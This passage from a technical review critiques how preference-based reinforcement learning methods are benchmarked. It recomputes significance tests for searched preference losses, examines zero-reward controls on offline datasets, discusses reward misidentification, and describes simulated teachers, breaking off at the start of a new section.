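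The two trajectories in a pair last 1,000 steps each and begin in the same state. A simulated teacher compares their total rewards using the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers varied the data in three ways:

- **Clean:** each pair has one trajectory from the original agent and one from the target agent. The average gap is about 2,200 points, so the formula almost never produces a wrong label.
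- **Noisy:** the pairs are the same, but a program flips each label with a probability of 10, 20 or 30%.
- **Mixed quality:** each trajectory comes from either agent at random. In about a quarter of the pairs, both come from the original agent, so even the preferred trajectory shows the behaviour that the learner should give up.

They also tried a teacher that errs more often when two rewards are close. This teacher gave much the same results as random flips, but they report no figures for it.

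### The losses and the search

The baselines are eight published preference losses and plain imitation of the preferred trajectories, which language-model researchers call supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The losses differ mainly in whether they include imitation. DPO and IPO start from a policy already trained with SFT. IPO replaces DPO's sigmoid with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log ratios towards a fixed target. CPO and ORPO drop the reference policy and add an imitation term to the loss. SimPO has neither a reference policy nor an imitation term, and compares the two trajectories by their average log probability per step. SLiC-HF has an imitation term and stops pushing the trajectories apart once the preferred one is ahead by a set margin.

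Alfano and colleagues wrote down a family that contains several of these losses. In its one-step form, training maximises

ψ(π(w)) + λ × g( f(π(w)) − f(π(l)) ),

where π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected trajectory. The function ψ controls imitation, f transforms the probabilities before the comparison, and the outer function g sets how much a given gap between them counts. Choosing the logarithm for ψ, the log odds for f and log sigmoid for g gives ORPO.

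The search replaces these functions with small neural networks, constrained so that their output can only rise with their input, and adjusts them by an evolutionary method:

1. Change the networks' parameters in 128 random directions, both forwards and backwards, to get 256 slightly different losses.
2. Train one agent with each loss on a preference dataset.
3. Run each agent for 100 episodes and average its true return.
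4. Move the parameters towards the changes that gave higher returns, and repeat.

Each search on Three-legged Ant ran for 256 generations, training 65,536 agents and scoring more than six million episodes. The agents learn only from preference labels, but the search uses the hidden reward throughout. The researchers ran searches on different datasets, with g either learned or fixed at log sigmoid, and report nine discovered losses.

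They tuned each baseline's own settings separately for each dataset and report the best result, while each discovered loss kept the same settings across datasets. This slightly favours the baselines. However, the paper lists a single learning rate and batch size for all methods, so the search could fit its losses to those values, while the older losses had to use them as given.

### Recomputing the comparison

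The table gives the results of Welch's t-test for each condition, comparing the best discovered loss with the best of the nine baselines. An appendix adds two more published losses. One of them, a DPO variant called f-DPO, scores 3,192 ± 76 with 10% flipped labels, slightly above the best baseline in that condition. Using f-DPO as the comparison would lower t from 6.4 to 5.7.

| Labels | Best discovered loss | Best baseline | Difference | 95% interval | t | p |
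|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,931 ± 69 | SimPO, 3,683 ± 78 | 248 | 39 to 457 | 2.4 | 0.021 |
| Mixed quality | 3,627 ± 79 | SimPO, 3,117 ± 185 | 510 | 100 to 920 | 2.5 | 0.016 |
| 10% flipped | 3,834 ± 82 | IPO, 3,162 ± 66 | 672 | 460 to 884 | 6.4 | below 0.0001 |
| 20% flipped | 3,735 ± 84 | DPO, 2,530 ± 97 | 1,205 | 947 to 1,463 | 9.4 | below 0.0001 |
| 30% flipped | 3,417 ± 82 | SFT, 2,049 ± 33 | 1,368 | 1,188 to 1,548 | 15.5 | below 0.0001 |

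All five differences are significant at the 0.05 level. The paper's main results table covers four of the conditions (the 20% results are in an appendix), so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0125. The p-values for flipped labels are well below this threshold, but those for clean and mixed-quality data are above it. All the differences remain significant if we instead control the false discovery rate. The evidence is very strong for flipped labels and moderate for the other two conditions.

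The sizes of the gains follow the same pattern. On clean labels, SimPO already covers 90% of the distance from the original agent's score to the target agent's, which leaves little room for improvement. With 30% of labels flipped, SFT covers 16% and the discovered loss covers 78%. DPO and IPO score below 1,700 on these noisy labels, so training with either loss made the original agent worse.

In the clean comparison, a standard error of 69 over 25 agents implies a standard deviation of 345, and SimPO's standard deviation is 390. Detecting a true gain of 248 points with 80% power would take about 35 agents per method. An experiment with five agents per method, a common number in this field, would detect that gain about 15% of the time.

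Taken literally, the claim to beat *all* baselines fails one significance test that the table leaves out. With 10% of labels flipped, SimPO averages 2,314, which is 1,520 points below the discovered loss, but its standard error is 752, giving a t of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.056. This is poor evidence that SimPO might be just as good, because a standard error that large means some of the 25 agents finished far below zero, and t-tests are unreliable for methods that sometimes collapse. SimPO's standard error of 185 on mixed-quality data may have a similar cause, since one agent scoring about 4,000 points below the rest would explain most of it. A count of failed agents would be more useful than either standard error.

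### What the 25 agents repeat

Each of the 25 agents is a new training run with a finished loss, but what else changed between agents is less clear. Alfano and colleagues answer the conference checklist's request to name the sources of variation behind their error bars only with "Each quantity is reported with a standard error." They do not say whether each agent learned from a fresh set of 1,280 pairs. All the pairs come from one original agent and one target agent.

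The larger omission is that the paper never repeats a search from a new starting point, and gives only one discovered loss for each configuration. This does not matter to someone who wants to use one of these losses on Three-legged Ant. But the paper also proposes evolutionary search as a way to find good losses, and the sample for that claim is nine searches, all different. Their losses average between 3,206 and 3,931 on clean data, with an overall mean of 3,659, slightly below SimPO's 3,683. This is a harsh test, since none of the nine searches used clean data, but it shows that the choice of search changes the score far more than the ± of 69 would suggest.

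One loss, found by searching on data with 30% of labels flipped, has four of the five winning scores in the table. The fifth, on mixed-quality data, belongs to a loss found by searching on mixed-quality data. It is encouraging that one loss does well on clean labels and at three levels of noise without retuning, and it is unlikely to have come out on top four times by luck. But its four wins count as only one success of the search.

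The researchers searched for a loss that optimised the true reward on Three-legged Ant, then scored it on the same task. Retraining on new seeds removes the selection bias from lucky runs, but the loss is still fitted to that task.

### Where the gain comes from

The most useful finding is that the discovered losses push harder on a pair as the policy comes to order it correctly, whereas DPO pushes less. Alfano and colleagues give a simplified formula for the loss found on mixed-quality data. Apart from an imitation term, it is 1.7d + 0.33d² + 0.36d³, where d is log π(w) − log π(l), the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected trajectories. The push on d, which is the formula's derivative, is 1.7 when the two trajectories are equally likely, 3.4 when d is 1 and 7.3 when d is 2. For log sigmoid, which DPO uses, the corresponding values are 0.5, 0.27 and 0.12.

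They tested this idea with a simple hand-written loss, Linear Preference Optimization (LPO), which pushes equally hard however far ahead the preferred trajectory already is. LPO is SLiC-HF with an infinite margin, so comparing the two isolates the effect of continuing to push. LPO scores higher in all five conditions. It gains 519 points on clean data, 363 on mixed-quality data and 1,288 with 10% flipped labels, each with a t above 4. The gains in the two noisier conditions are not significant. This is the kind of controlled experiment that Jordan and colleagues ask for, and it is better evidence about why the losses work than the ranking is.

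Comparing LPO with the discovered losses shows how much the search adds. Each of the last three columns below reports a single loss across all conditions, which avoids choosing the best loss separately for each row.

| Labels | Best baseline | LPO | Discovered, g fixed (found at 10% noise) | Discovered, g learned (found at 30% noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,683 ± 78 | 3,774 ± 102 | 3,789 ± 60 | 3,931 ± 69 |
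| Mixed quality | 3,117 ± 185 | 2,841 ± 46 | 3,210 ± 60 | 3,244 ± 55 |
| 10% flipped | 3,162 ± 66 | 3,617 ± 69 | 3,813 ± 47 | 3,834 ± 82 |
| 20% flipped | 2,530 ± 97 | 2,705 ± 370 | 3,280 ± 83 | 3,735 ± 84 |
| 30% flipped | 2,049 ± 33 | 1,569 ± 156 | 3,279 ± 83 | 3,417 ± 82 |

On clean data, the best discovered loss leads LPO by 157 points, a difference that is not significant (p ≈ 0.21). With 10% of labels flipped, the lead is 217 points and borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). LPO falls far behind on mixed-quality data and at the two higher noise levels. The loss with g fixed at log sigmoid keeps nearly all of the advantage under noise, but its leads over SimPO on clean and mixed-quality data could easily be due to chance.

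Alfano and colleagues report that one-step searches with g fixed always arrived at a variation of CPO with different weights on its terms. Ordinary CPO scores 2,967 with 10% of labels flipped and 2,000 with 30%, while the discovered fixed-g loss scores 3,813 and 3,279. If reweighted CPO closely approximates the discovered loss, most of the gain under noise comes from adjusting constants in a known loss, though standard CPO lacks one of those constants. Similarly, a search over SLiC-HF's margin would have found LPO if it had gone high enough. The improvement is still real, but both points suggest that better-tuned baselines could have closed much of the gap.

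### The same losses on Hopper

An appendix describes a second task, in which a randomly initialised agent learns Hopper from 5,120 trajectory pairs. The trajectories come from an expert with a return of about 2,100 and a poor agent with a return of about 900. The results cover five existing losses and three of the label conditions. The table compares the averages with those on Three-legged Ant.

| Loss | Clean: Ant | Clean: Hopper | Mixed: Ant | Mixed: Hopper | 10% flipped: Ant | 10% flipped: Hopper |
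|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 3,683 | 2,027 | 3,117 | 1,460 | 2,314 | 1,794 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,049 | 2,937 | 1,606 | 3,162 | 739 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 1,796 | 2,766 | 458 | 3,082 | 693 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,078 | 2,322 | 1,078 | 2,967 | 1,813 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,022 | 2,500 | 1,039 | 2,841 | 1,710 |

Alfano and colleagues write that "Our Hopper results confirm our conclusions in the TLA [Three-legged Ant] setting", but their figures only partly support this. IPO and SimPO are the best two on mixed-quality data on both robots, which fits the conclusion that losses without an imitation term work better on such data. But DPO, which also lacks the term, drops from third place on TLA to last on Hopper, well below the poor agent.

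With 10% flipped labels, the losses rank in nearly opposite orders on the two robots. IPO leads on Ant, where it beats CPO by 195 points (t = 2.2), but on Hopper it scores 739 against CPO's 1,813. If the ± on Hopper is again a standard error, that difference has a t of about 9. SimPO's poor results under noise on Ant were attributed to its having neither an imitation term nor an earlier SFT phase, yet on Hopper SimPO is level with CPO and the two losses with an SFT phase collapse. The rank correlation between the two robots, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.1 on clean data, 0.5 on mixed-quality data and −0.6 with flipped labels. Five losses are too few to estimate such correlations well, but a user who chose IPO for a noisy Hopper dataset because of the Ant results would have done badly.

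The two tasks differ in the robot, the number of pairs and whether the agent starts out trained, so the data cannot show which of these caused the reversal. Pre-training is a plausible cause, because the pre-trained ant can already walk and only has to change its gait, while the hopper has to learn everything from the recordings, including the mislabelled ones.

One sentence in the appendix describes SimPO as the only algorithm that significantly outperforms the poor agent on mixed-quality data, but this conflicts with the results beside it. IPO scores 1,606 ± 91, higher than SimPO's 1,460 ± 94, and CPO and ORPO also exceed 900 by at least five times their stated errors. The sentence may be left over from an earlier set of results. The 2024 version concentrated on ORPO because it "largely outperforms DPO in all settings we have considered", but in the later Ant results DPO has a higher average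 than ORPO in four of the five conditions.

The Hopper results include no discovered loss, although the paper lists settings for a 128-generation search on Hopper. The obvious test of generality would be to take the loss found on Ant with 30% flipped labels and use it to train 25 agents on each Hopper dataset. That would require 75 agents, about a third of the number used in one generation of the search.

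### From the ant to language models

The researchers are mainly interested in language models, and their evidence for transfer changed between versions. In 2024, they applied discovered losses directly to a language model, with the outer function still fixed at log sigmoid, and reported better results than ORPO on mixed-quality data. A later version instead applied the lesson about continuing to push in a hand-designed loss called CoLPO. CoLPO works like LPO, except that it stops pushing at a set margin and pushes only while the preferred answer remains probable enough. The second limit keeps training from widening the gap by making both answers unlikely.

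They trained Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, on a public preference dataset with CoLPO and three existing losses. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for such judges' bias toward longer answers.

| Loss | Win rate against GPT-4 | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLPO | 31.9 ± 1.7% | 24.0 ± 0.2% | 2,391 |
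| CPO | 26.0 ± 1.5% | 21.1 ± 0.3% | 1,623 |
| ORPO | 24.5 ± 1.5% | 19.3 ± 0.3% | 1,679 |
| SLiC-HF | 16.8 ± 1.3% | 13.2 ± 0.3% | 3,016 |

CoLPO's lead over CPO is 6.0 percentage points, or 2.6 standard errors. Its answers are almost 50% longer, and controlling for length cuts the lead to 2.9 points. The standard errors of the raw win rates are what one would expect from asking a single trained model about 800 questions. They don't include variation between training runs, so the comparison resembles testing one Hopper policy over many episodes. It is unknown how much a second training run would change the win rates. All four losses used the same learning rate and β, without the separate tuning that the baselines received on Ant.

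The new loss did keep pushing the preferred and rejected answers apart on this task too. In the last batch of training, the preferred answers' log probability exceeded the rejected answers' by 10.2 with CoLPO and by 2.4 with ORPO.

In the final version, Alfano and colleagues replaced CoLPO with another hand-designed loss, TA-MPO, which begins mostly as imitation and shifts weight to the comparison between answers as training proceeds. They report that it significantly improves on the baselines. The discovered losses with a learned outer function, which produced all the winning scores on Ant, did poorly on the language model. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on the Ant task. That explanation is plausible, since the search fitted three flexible functions using tens of thousands of agents. The functions were also fitted to the probabilities of 1,000-step robot trajectories, and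 the probability of a written answer may fall outside that range.

### The case for cheap diagnostic tasks

Alfano and colleagues argue that comparing preference losses on language models is expensive and noisy, depends on model size and many settings, and ends with a judgement about which answer is better. They do not present Three-legged Ant as a substitute for language models, but on a simulated robot the true reward is known, and researchers can change the share of wrong labels while holding everything else constant. Their Ant results rest on more than 2,500 trained agents, not counting the searches, and they ran everything on four graphics processors. Nobody could afford that many runs with language models, and with far fewer runs, SimPO's collapse under noise and LPO's advantage over SLiC-HF would have been hard to establish.

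Used this way, a task that takes little compute is a source of hypotheses to test elsewhere, as the researchers did. There is also a little evidence that the ranking on Ant carries over to the language model. At every noise level on Ant, CPO is ahead of ORPO and ORPO is ahead of SLiC-HF, which matches the order of their win rates on the language model. But the order of three losses would match by chance one time in six, and on clean data SLiC-HF is ahead of ORPO on Ant. Training the remaining baselines on the same language model, several times each, would give a much better test of how well rankings on Ant carry over.

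## Whether the tasks depend on the preferences

On Three-legged Ant, an agent that learned nothing from its labels would keep its initial gait and score about 1,700, far below the target agent's 3,900, so a high score is evidence that the agent learned from preferences. On many popular tasks, a high score is not evidence of this, because an agent can do well with a reward of zero at every step. A gain on such a task can be large and statistically significant without showing that one method learns more from preferences than another.

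Two control conditions can show when a task doesn't depend on the preferences. Researchers keep the dataset and the learning algorithm but replace the learned reward, first with a useless one, such as zero everywhere, and then with the ground-truth reward. If the two scores are close, the task can't be used to tell a good reward model from a bad one.

### How a useless reward can produce a good policy

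The problem mainly affects offline learning, where the agent trains on recorded behaviour and cannot try new actions. It can only guess the future reward of actions missing from the recordings, and an algorithm that picks the actions with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones it has overestimated. Offline algorithms therefore avoid or penalise actions that are rare in the data, an approach known as *pessimism*. If the recorded behaviour is good, staying close to it is a good policy whatever reward the agent is trained on.

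Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, work this out for Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions with different weights:

weight = e^((R − V) / β).

R is the total reward that followed the action in the recording, V is the average total from that state, and β is a constant. If every reward is zero, R and V are zero too, so every action gets a weight of 1 and AWR becomes plain imitation.

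A constant reward can still be informative because some episodes end early. Suppose every step earns one point, and the recordings contain two attempts from the same state on Hopper. One falls after 100 more steps and the other lasts 300, so V is their average, 200. With β at 100, the weights are 0.37 and 2.7, and AWR imitates the longer attempt about seven times as strongly. The episode lengths therefore provide information about hopping that the reward for each step does not.

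More pessimistic algorithms can exploit episode length even when the reward is zero. If the recordings stop when the robot falls, there is no data on the states after a fall, and the algorithm assigns them lower values than any recorded state. The best policy is then to stay in the recorded states. On Hopper this means staying upright and, if the recorded robot was hopping forward, hopping forward too.

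Agents that practise in the simulator depend much more on the reward than agents trained on recordings, because they have no recorded behaviour to stay close to. Episodes that end early can still give them information about the task, which is why Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks in 2017.

### Seventeen datasets with the reward removed

Shin, Dragan and Brown trained AWR on 17 D4RL datasets with the true reward, with zero, and with a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. Each score is an average over three seeds. They also list a "random" score, apparently the return of a policy that acts at random, since it is the same for every dataset with the same robot. They measured how much performance depends on the reward as

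degradation = (true-reward score − best control) / (true-reward score − worst control),

counting negative values as zero. The table shows nine of the 17 datasets, with scores as raw returns.

| Dataset | Degradation | True reward | Zero | Constant | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 87.3% | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 86.3% | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
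| Flow-Merge-Random | 57.7% | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 20.0% | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert | 11.4% | 669.9 | 560.5 | 401.7 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium-Replay | 4.6% | 4,138.2 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium | 2.5% | 4,096.0 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | −285.8 |
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 0% | 1,045.6 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 18.3 |
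| Hopper-Expert | 0% | 571.7 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 18.3 |

Shin and colleagues set the cut-off at 20% and kept five datasets: the two mazes, Flow-Merge (a traffic simulation), HalfCheetah-Random and Kitchen-Complete (a robot arm operating kitchen appliances). HalfCheetah-Random was the only one of the ten Hopper and HalfCheetah datasets they kept, and it was exactly at the cut-off. On four of the five Hopper datasets, the constant reward did better than the true one.

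The rejected datasets can make reward learning look more successful than it is. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, rewards learned from preferences scored between 94 and 100 on HalfCheetah-Medium-Replay. By the same calculation, the constant reward scores 95. On Maze2D-Umaze, the best learned reward scored 93.5 and the constant reward only 13, so the high score there reflects what the agent learned from its labels.

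Some datasets may instead have failed the check because the algorithm learned badly with any reward, which also leaves the controls close together. Shin and colleagues explain the results on expert data by saying that imitating an expert is enough. But AWR evidently failed to imitate the expert on HalfCheetah-Expert, since it scored only 468 there with the true reward, against 4,096 on the medium-quality data.

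### The survival instinct

Li, Misra and colleagues, a different group from the one behind RLDiscover, ran a much larger test in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained around 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, mainly on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. For the reward, they used either the true values, zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true values multiplied by −1. Each D4RL and Meta-World score is an average over ten seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed.

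"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" uses "survival instinct" to mean an algorithm's tendency to stay within the recorded data. It proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives while staying within that data. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the algorithm will learn a good policy almost regardless of the reward.

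The table shows results for ATAC, which provably has this property, and IQL, a common choice in offline preference-learning papers. Scores are on the D4RL scale.

| Dataset and algorithm | True | Zero | Random | Negated | True, falls removed | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.1 | 53.3 |
| Hopper-Medium-Replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 99.4 | 26.7 |
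| Hopper-Medium-Replay, IQL | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 26.7 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium-Replay, IQL | 43.7 | 36.1 | 35.3 | 18.1 | – | 35.9 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert, IQL | 94.8 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 | – | 67.9 |
| HalfCheetah-Expert, IQL | 96.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 | – | 92.9 |

On Hopper-Medium, ATAC did better with a reward for doing the opposite of the task than with the true reward. Imitation scored only 53.3, so copying good behaviour can't fully explain this. In this dataset, longer episodes have almost proportionally higher scores, so an agent that avoids falling will also score well. The replay datasets mix behaviour from many stages of training and offer more ways to stay within the data, so the reward matters more. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate how well the agent did.

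In the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker, Li and colleagues also deleted the recorded steps in which the robot falls, which makes IQL's results hard to interpret. When they deleted these steps but kept the true reward, IQL's score on Hopper-Medium-Replay dropped from 61.0 to 6.1, below the 16.5 it scored with zero reward. The gap between 61.0 and 16.5 is therefore not evidence that IQL needs the reward on this dataset. The deletion barely affected ATAC, and the HalfCheetah runs did not involve it.

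Li and colleagues also gave the wrong-reward agents a little help. For each dataset and reward, they tried up to four combinations of settings and chose the one with the best true score. They reported results on new seeds, but they had still chosen the settings using true scores, which a useless reward would not provide.

The two studies got different results on some datasets. On Hopper-Medium-Replay, AWR's score did not drop without the true reward, while ATAC's fell by a third. Whether the reward matters for a task depends on both the dataset and the algorithm, so a paper that uses a new algorithm needs to run its own controls.

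### Datasets that need the reward

In response, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets for *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. For eight Meta-World tasks, they trained agents with the true reward, recorded everything the agents did, and stopped when the success rate was around 50%. The actual rates ranged from 32% to 78% because they checked only every 50,000 steps. The recordings therefore mix early failures with later successes, so staying close to the recorded behaviour is not enough to perform well. They built three DeepMind Control datasets in a similar way, and three more for Meta-World that combine expert behaviour with random actions and behaviour from other tasks.

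Choi and colleagues published both controls for every dataset. The table shows success rates on the eight main tasks, averaged over six seeds. The controls use IQL, and the four preference methods each used 500 labels. "Basic" is an ordinary reward model, and PT is the Transformer reward model in PT+IQL. LiRE, their method, places each new segment in a ranked list, so a few comparisons yield many ordered pairs.

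| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Basic | PT | DPPO | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 88.3 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 22.9 | 3.9 | 67.2 |
| Box Close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 10.2 | 51.5 |
| Dial Turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 50.2 | 68.7 | 26.7 | 79.1 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 79.8 | 43.1 | 10.5 | 77.5 |
| Button Press Topdown Wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 79.1 |
| Sweep Into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 49.1 |
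| Drawer Open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 | 88.7 | 35.9 | 99.4 |
| Lever Pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 82.4 | 10.1 | 95.7 |
| Average | 86.1 | 10.3 | 40.4 | 40.9 | 15.2 | 74.8 |

On three tasks (both button tasks and Sweep Into), the basic reward model does no better than a reward of zero. On a dataset like Hopper-Medium, the same failure could have gone unnoticed. Short training was part of the cause. When Choi and colleagues trained the reward model for 5,000 passes through the labels instead of 300, its average rose from 40.4 to 56.7, and it beat zero reward on all eight tasks.

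On six D4RL datasets, DPPO led PT+IQL by 11.1 points on average, but on these datasets it trails by 25.8 and barely exceeds zero reward. Shin and colleagues had tested four of the six D4RL datasets and rejected all four. The reversal makes DPPO's lead on D4RL weak evidence that it learns more from labels. That lead may still reflect preferences to some extent, because the robots also differ between the two sets of datasets and a rival group ran DPPO here with its published settings.

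### What recent papers use

The D4RL locomotion datasets were standard in 2023, when An et al. and Hejna et al. used them. None of the six 2026 papers in the earlier table of reporting practices uses them for its main comparison. They mostly use Meta-World, the DeepMind Control Suite or newer suites, and OPRIDE includes D4RL's AntMaze datasets, which require navigation. Six papers are too few to show that the field has stopped using the locomotion datasets.

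The reward can also matter little in Meta-World, where Li and colleagues' agents often succeeded with wrong rewards. On Peg Insert Side, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the negated reward. Li and colleagues had modified the tasks so that an episode ended when the arm reached its goal, and this early ending marked success in the data. They note that data from the standard version, where every episode lasts 500 steps, generally lacks this clue. A reader therefore needs to know how researchers recorded the data and whether episodes could end early.

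Some papers include a partial control without calling it one. For PAWS, one of the baselines is plain imitation, which doesn't use the preference labels. With 50 labels, imitation still reaches about nine tenths of PAWS's success rate. A reader would also need PAWS's success rate with perfect reward information to judge whether the remaining tenth is a large or small part of what preferences could add.

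### The usable range of a task

The *usable range* of a task is the gap between the two controls:

usable range = score with ground-truth reward − score with useless reward.

A method's share of that range is its own score minus the useless-reward score, divided by the range. All the scores should come from the same dataset and algorithm. Zero or random rewards can serve as the lower control. Negated rewards are unsuitable because they carry information about the task and point the agent in the wrong direction. A direct method like DPO has no reward to replace, so the natural equivalent is training it on random preference labels.

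Suppose an older method scores 93.3 on HalfCheetah-Expert and a new one scores 96.3 (invented figures). The raw score improves by about 3%. But IQL scored 92.9 with zero reward and 96.8 with the true reward, so the usable range is only 3.9 points. The older method covers 10% of that range and the new one covers 87%. On Lever Pull, where the range is 97.2 points, the same three-point gain would cover 3%.

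The published D4RL results contain a similar case. DPPO trailed PT+IQL by 1.5 points on HalfCheetah-Medium-Replay and led by 9.0 on HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert. Li and colleagues' zero-reward results for IQL give usable ranges of 7.6 and 38.3 points, so the loss covers 20% of its range and the gain 23%. Relative to these ranges, the seemingly negligible loss is about as large as the gain. These percentages are rough because they combine scores from two research groups and DPPO doesn't use IQL. They also depend on the choice of control: with random rewards as the lower control, the gain covers 38% of its range.

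Comparing methods takes more runs on a task with a narrow range. On HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert, PT+IQL's scores had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If scores on HalfCheetah-Expert varied as much, then by the earlier formula it would take 15 runs per method to distinguish perfect reward information from none, and more than 370 to detect a gain of a fifth of the range. On Lever Pull, detecting a gain of a fifth of the range would take about five runs per method, even with a standard deviation of ten points.

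Dividing by a small range magnifies noise, so papers should report the raw scores and both controls alongside any percentage. The percentage can also exceed 100, since a learned reward can be easier for an algorithm to optimise than the true reward. On Button Press Topdown Wall, LiRE scored 79.1 against 56.3 for the true reward, or 142% of the range.

### Accurate reward models that train poor policies

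Even when a task depends on the reward, a reward model that predicts labels well can fail to produce a good policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 labelled pairs for three simulated tasks. They then trained agents from scratch on the learned rewards, with free practice in the simulator, and compared them with agents trained on the true reward. They averaged the results over three seeds.

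| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning worked, but the reward model gave the highest scores to the wrong behaviour. On Reacher, the agent trained on the learned reward collected 45.0 points of that reward, while the successful agent would have collected only 3.4. The Reacher arm folded up and spun as fast as it could, because high speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the training data. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, and the robot carried it past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

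Label accuracy doesn't reveal such errors because the test pairs come from the same kinds of behaviour as the training pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches for the behaviour the model scores highest, which may be unlike anything in either set. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion* and relates it to a known failure in ordinary reinforcement learning, seen in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of fetching it.

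Validation accuracy is not a reliable way to rank reward models. Tien and colleagues found that some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on fewer labels. In the feeding task, when the reward model's input left out information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent with equally limited observations succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

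Tien and colleagues chose tasks that show the problem, so their results don't indicate how common it is. They also collected all the labels before training the policy. Systems such as PEBBLE keep collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour during training, so the teacher can mark down the spinning arm once it appears. A paper that reports only label accuracy still omits the result that matters, the return of a policy trained on the learned reward.

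Pessimistic offline algorithms may hide this kind of error because they keep the agent close to behaviour on which the reward model is accurate. The same model could then look adequate in an offline test and fail when the agent trains online. Tien and colleagues tried to get similar protection in online training by penalising behaviour unlike the training data, but the agent exploited the penalty too and its performance got worse.

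## Simulated teachers and human judges

Most of the labels described so far came from the ground-truth reward. Researchers can generate these labels instantly and use the same reward to score the trained policy exactly, whereas people label too slowly for quick tests of many methods.

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) needed 4 hours and 43 minutes to train one drone policy on 1,000 labels from a person. Methods such as PEBBLE collect labels on the agent's own recent behaviour, so each run needs new ones. At that rate, comparing four methods on ten tasks with ten runs each would take about 1,900 hours.

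Simulated labels don't show whether people would prefer the same behaviour, or whether a method can cope with the errors people make. For a paper that claims to beat older methods, the most important question is whether human labels would change the ranking of the methods. The claim would still hold if human labels lowered every method's score by a fifth.

### The simulated teacher in B-Pref

Lee and colleagues wrote a teacher with five adjustable settings. Given two segments, the program works through these steps:

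1. Add up the ground-truth reward of each segment. If both totals are below a threshold, discard the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, call it a tie. The reward model then trains towards a prediction of 50%.
3. Otherwise, pick a winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, after multiplying the rewards by a rationality constant β. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at very large β the segment with the higher total always wins. A discount γ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted by shrinking the rewards from early in the segment.
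4. With probability ε, report the opposite of the choice.

Oracle, the perfect teacher, never skips a query, makes a mistake or discounts earlier steps. Five other teachers each differ from it in one way. Stoc sets β to 1, which gives the plain Bradley-Terry probabilities. Mistake flips 10% of labels. Myopic sets γ to 0.9, which gives the last ten steps of a 50-step segment about 65% of the total weight. Skip and Equal use the thresholds, which are 10% of the current policy's average reward per segment. If a policy averages 600 points over 1,000 steps, it averages 30 per 50-step segment, so Equal labels two segments a tie when their rewards differ by less than 3.

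Changing one setting at a time isolates its effect, but a real person probably skips queries, makes mistakes and forgets all at once. The same setting can also have different effects on different tasks. For example, with β fixed at 1, the Stoc teacher makes many errors where rewards are small and almost none where they are large.

Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and PrefPPO ten times with each teacher on Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk, Button Press and Sweep Into. Both methods learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two teachers that report wrong winners at random. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model towards 95% certainty instead of 100%, barely helped. On Quadruped-walk, Skip and Equal gave better results than Oracle, possibly because Oracle names a winner however small the gap, and the reward model is then trained to fit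 differences that hardly matter.

PEBBLE's lead over PrefPPO survived most changes of teacher, but it was often large, so this says little about methods that are close together.

### Closer rivals under different teachers

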